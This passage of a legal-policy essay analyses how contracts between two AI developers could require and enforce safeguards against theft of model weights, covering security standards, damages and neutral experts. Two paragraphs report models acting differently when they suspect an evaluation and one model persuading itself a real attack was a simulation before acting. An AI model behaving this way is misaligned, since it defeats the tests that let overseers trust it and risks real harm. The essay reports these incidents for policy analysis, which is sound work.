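| Proxy | Safeguards that A knew of and declined | Controls that A lacked and others have | Gaps between the cluster and A's best-protected systems, or A's framework |
| Comparator | A reasonable developer in A's position | Other leading developers | A itself |
| Main documents | Warnings, refused requests, budgets | A's settings, rivals' published policies | Settings for both systems, A's framework |
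| Experts' task | Say which further steps were worth their cost | Say what most developers do | Say whether the two systems need the same protection |
| Gross lapse | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Marginal lapse | Probably no breach | Almost certainly no breach | Breach if A's other secrets already had the delayed system |
| Remedy besides damages | Order unlikely | Order to add a named control | Order to match what A does elsewhere |

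### How each wording handles the two lapses

Under the best-efforts wording, the judge would probably ask, as Delaware's Supreme Court did in *Williams*, whether A took all reasonable steps. The gross lapse is easy to decide because the missing step was cheap, A had used it before, and a manager refused it in writing. For the marginal lapse, B's expert would have to show that no reasonable developer would have waited five months. A would reply that it spent the $4 million on fixing known flaws faster. A's expert would argue, as Alacrita warns experts, that one programme shouldn't be judged without looking at what else needed the company's money. B's best hope is a message written before July in which A's engineers called the delay indefensible.

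Under the industry wording, the judge would look at what other developers do, and B does not have their files. A court can order companies outside the lawsuit to produce documents, but they would fight an order to reveal their security to two competitors. B would therefore start with published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out what eleven developers have written about securing weights. At least seven of them promise some control over who can reach the weights, so giving 600 people download access looks like a departure from custom. Only Microsoft and Amazon mention encryption in the quoted passages, and no passage mentions two-person approval. METR shortened some of the policies, so other developers may use these controls even though the passages don't mention them. On this evidence, B would win on the number of people with access but might lose on the missing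 two-person approval rule.

A claim based on the marginal lapse fails under this wording. Microsoft writes that its most dangerous future models will "likely" need physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, which is close to the system that A delayed, but one company's expectation about future models is not industry practice. A could also cite the security reviews that Faisal describes. If even OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, a theft by such a service is consistent with industry-standard safeguards.

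Under the own-secrets wording, a court would compare how A protected its weights with how it protected its other secrets, and the evidence for both would be in A's files, as it was under the contract with Johnson & Johnson. If A required two-person approval for its chip designs but not for its weights, the gross lapse is plain. This is also the only wording under which B would probably win on the marginal lapse, provided A had already installed the delayed system around its other secrets; if A had installed it nowhere, B would lose.

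A drafter could easily miss that a model's weights may be A's most valuable secret, in which case the clause compares them with themselves. It should refer to A's most valuable secrets "other than model weights". Even then, A can argue that the comparison is unfair because weights, unlike a design document, have to be loaded onto thousands of chips to serve customers. The judge would need experts to say which differences in protection result from this and which from neglect.

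The reference to A's framework adds only what the framework contains. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves room for many excuses. xAI writes that its security can stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state. That statement would be hard to defend if a criminal gang took xAI's weights. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quoted, covered criminals, corporate spies and its own employees, but covered state attackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods. A developer with that policy would answer that it did not cover the thief in the marginal version.

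Whichever wording applies, B may also be free to stop performing its own obligations if A's breach was serious enough. That is an ordinary contract remedy, but here it would release a second developer from its duty to guard dangerous weights.

### Obstacles peculiar to AI

A drug company's expert can compare a decision with hundreds of other drug programmes in commercial databases. There are perhaps a dozen developers to compare with A, and fewer at the frontier. Alacrita advises experts to use several imperfect matches rather than look for a perfect one, but that works only if the companies being compared disclose what they do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and was opaque in key areas. The own-secrets wording avoids this obstacle because it doesn't require a comparison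 with another company.

Security practice also changes faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic listed twelve updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of safety goals, between April and October 2026. In May it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported building prototypes and planned to put some systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". An expert testifying in 2029 about what was reasonable in 2026 would have to specify the month, because a developer could defend the lack of isolation more easily in May than in November.

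The protection required can depend on how capable a model is, and capability is becoming harder to measure. Google DeepMind's framework recommends its second security level for a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, its third for one that greatly accelerates AI research and its fourth for one that automates that research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in its models' capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). If A's tests have the same problem, the parties could agree on what each level requires and still dispute which level applied to the stolen model.

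Some of the best evidence may be too sensitive to use openly. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Because B is one of those developers, a judge might let only its outside lawyers and experts read such material. If so, B's own engineers, who understand the subject best, could not help. If a government traced the theft, the evidence may be classified. The United States can withhold state secrets even in a lawsuit between private parties, and judges have sometimes dismissed cases that could not go on without them. Wang and colleagues note that companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments.

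A's own AI agents create a different problem of proof. Agents that write code on the cluster may be able to reach the weights, so A's safeguards include tests of whether those agents would misuse their access. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in 96 percent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so a clean result is weak evidence that A's safeguards were adequate.

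Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If an agent leaked A's weights because of such a mistake, B would have to prove that A should have foreseen it. B would do better to rely on access settings, because it can prove that the agent had permission to copy the weights without explaining why the agent did so.

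Proving loss may be the hardest obstacle. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, and that they had reported the findings to the US government, according to The Korea Times' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in how data is protected* (2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public. If thieves stole such a model from A, the victims would be banks, governments and their customers. B might lose a few sales to people who use the stolen copy, but most businesses will not build a product on stolen property, and B might gain some of A's customers.

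Contract damages compensate B for its loss. If the delayed system had a 30 percent chance of stopping the thief, a judge could follow the earnout cases and award B 30 percent of its loss. But B would get nothing on this approach if it could not prove any loss.

### RAND's security levels as a yardstick

A published scale could replace some of the missing comparators. RAND's 2024 report is the obvious candidate because Google DeepMind uses it and the press now rates companies by it. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and recommends a set of measures for each of its five levels. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls these measures "preliminary" benchmarks in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and says that they roughly achieve each level.

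A contract that requires "RAND level 3" is ambiguous because the level includes both a result, being able to keep out criminal gangs, and a list of measures. If the contract requires the result, a theft by a gang is strong evidence of breach even if A had taken every measure on the list. If it requires the measures, A complies by taking all of them, even if someone still breaks in. The parties should choose the second meaning if they want a promise that a court can check, and accept that the list may turn out to be inadequate.

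Work on level 5, the top level, has gone further. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has 43 controls in ten families, built on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It aims at protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware. A court could not fault A in 2026 for lacking a facility that the standard schedules for 2028, but if A had promised to reach level 5, the court could ask whether A had started planning one.

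More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI developers, are helping to draft the standard, according to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The developers' involvement makes the controls more realistic but also gives the industry influence over the standard it would be judged by. For the middle levels, which matter most in a dispute today, RAND's preliminary list of controls is still the best available.

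Legislation may eventually set minimum safeguards. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that, from 1 January 2027, will require large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights. No court has yet decided what those safeguards must include. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal of November 2026, would have US agencies publish, within six months, hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. It argues that without a common scale, courts face more uncertainty over liability. If the agencies did this, A and B could refer to an official list and drop most of their own.

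### Drafting responses and what they cost

Naming an outside standard is the easiest improvement. The clause could require "the measures that RAND's 2024 report recommends for level 3, or any successor that the neutral expert adopts", with six months to meet each new version. Without an update rule, the list could go out of date, as the first Auris milestone did. But with one, each party accepts duties it has not seen, and a new measure may be immature. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). An expert who adopted that standard at once would oblige both developers to buy something nobody had shown to work in practice.

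The contract can also list what a developer may consider when deciding how much to do, and the important item is delay. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, thinks better security would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, which could slow development. If A may give delay unlimited weight, it can excuse almost any omission, including the refusal to restore the two-person rule, but a ban on considering delay would force it to accept a month's delay for a trivial gain. A workable compromise is to let A consider delay when choosing between measures that reach the named level, but not as a reason to fall below it. Lawyers will spend time negotiating such a list, and each factor gives the parties more to argue about at trial.

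A duty to keep records directly addresses B's lack of evidence. It could cover every copy of the weights, every change in who has access, and every exception to a control and the reason for it. The contract could add that a missing record counts against the party that should have kept it. Such records are feasible, since Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027. They are also dangerous, because a thief who obtained a full account of A's exceptions would know where to start. Other people who sue A could demand the same files, and staff who know this may write less candidly.

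The contract should require regular review of records as well as storage. According to the letter from Casar's office, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, and the company began reviewing transcripts of its evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The contract should also specify an event that triggers a report to the other side. Anthropic (2026) offers one in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal that treats any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, without requiring proof that anyone was hurt. A court can decide whether such a removal happened far more easily than whether A did its best.

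A neutral expert could inspect both developers and decide whether each had complied. Buyers and sellers of companies often leave accounting disputes to an accountant in this way, and courts seldom reopen the result. The expert would see evidence that B cannot. Anthropic (2025) set a precedent when it withheld some text of a pilot risk report from the public but gave METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An expert appointed before any theft would also be free of hindsight, and one whom both sides pay equally would have less reason to favour either.

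Yearly inspections might cost the two developers $3 million, more than the $1 million expected cost of a lawsuit in the earlier example, so they are worth buying only if they improve security. They could do so in Calfee and Craswell's model. With a sanction of $200 million, A's spending rises from nothing to about $133 million if inspections cut the noise from 100 to 20.

Testing may also become cheaper. Anthropic reports that an automated system for attacking its bioweapon filters matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where a bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Those filters stop users from getting dangerous answers, so the result does not show that a machine can test a data centre's security equally well. Cheaper testing also would not fix the other problems with relying on an expert. Few people are qualified, the developers may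 stop hiring one who is strict, and a mistake is hard to appeal. An expert asked whether A took all "reasonable" steps also has no more of a standard to apply than a judge does.

If the contract fixes the damages in advance, B does not have to prove its loss. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if the harm was hard to estimate at signing and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. The first condition favours B, but the second may not, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the contract. English law suits B better. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English judges have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. B's interest in A's safeguards is larger than any loss B could prove.

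A graduated scale would be easier to defend than a single figure. A might owe $2 million for a missing record, $20 million for a missing control, and $200 million if a thief got in because a control was missing. The scale would also reduce the incentive to overspend to avoid falling just short of the standard. The parties could direct most of the money to a fund for victims, but then B would have less reason to sue. They also cannot cap liability for lying at the agreed sum. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Supreme Court of Delaware held that a clause making one remedy exclusive could not, by itself, eliminate claims for fraud. If A deceived the neutral expert, B could sue for that as well.

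An order to perform is most useful before a theft. Suppose the expert finds in May that A has switched off the two-person rule. B could ask the court to order A to restore it within a week, which is specific enough to enforce and easy to check. The contract should say that money would be an inadequate remedy, because Delaware judges usually give weight to such a statement. B must also raise the request properly. In the Johnson & Johnson appeal, the sellers lost an argument for a further hearing on specific performance because they had raised it only in a footnote. The drawback of such an order is that it may keep a measure in place after better ones appear, and A would have to return to court to change it.

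A and B could combine most of these responses in a clause like this:

> Each developer will protect its model weights with the controls in the schedule, and with safeguards at least as strong as those it uses for its other trade secrets. It will log every copy of the weights and every exception to a control, and review the logs weekly. The neutral expert will inspect both developers every six months, decide whether each has complied, and update the schedule. A developer has 90 days to comply with an update or leave the contract.

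Under this clause, B would win on the gross lapse, probably before July. B would also win on the marginal lapse if the schedule included the delayed system or if A had already installed that system elsewhere. Three vacant security posts would still prove nothing unless the schedule set a minimum number of staff.

### Gaps that no drafting closes

A security team can follow every item in the schedule without much thought. A head of security who has lost interest will still sign the forms, including those for any items added later. An expert who visits twice a year may find him attentive both times.

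Some kinds of protection cannot be bought, however much a developer spends. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A contract can make A pay if a foreign intelligence service gets in, which turns the promise of effort into insurance, but it cannot give A defences that nobody has built. It also cannot do much to stop people from leaving with knowledge in their heads. In later work on algorithmic insights, RAND notes that a company can gather weights in one place and lock them up, whereas the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and expertise.

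A careful thief may also copy the weights and never publish them. If A's logs don't record the theft, nothing triggers a report, and neither developer learns that the clause failed to prevent it.

B may prefer not to enforce the clause even when it could. Both developers may be behind schedule, and each may find it cheaper to overlook the other's lapses than to hire enough staff. The neutral expert can report the lapses to them but cannot make either one sue. The people who would suffer from a stolen model are not parties to the contract. A and B could give those people a right to sue under it, but they have little reason to, because both would then face claims far larger than any they could bring against each other.
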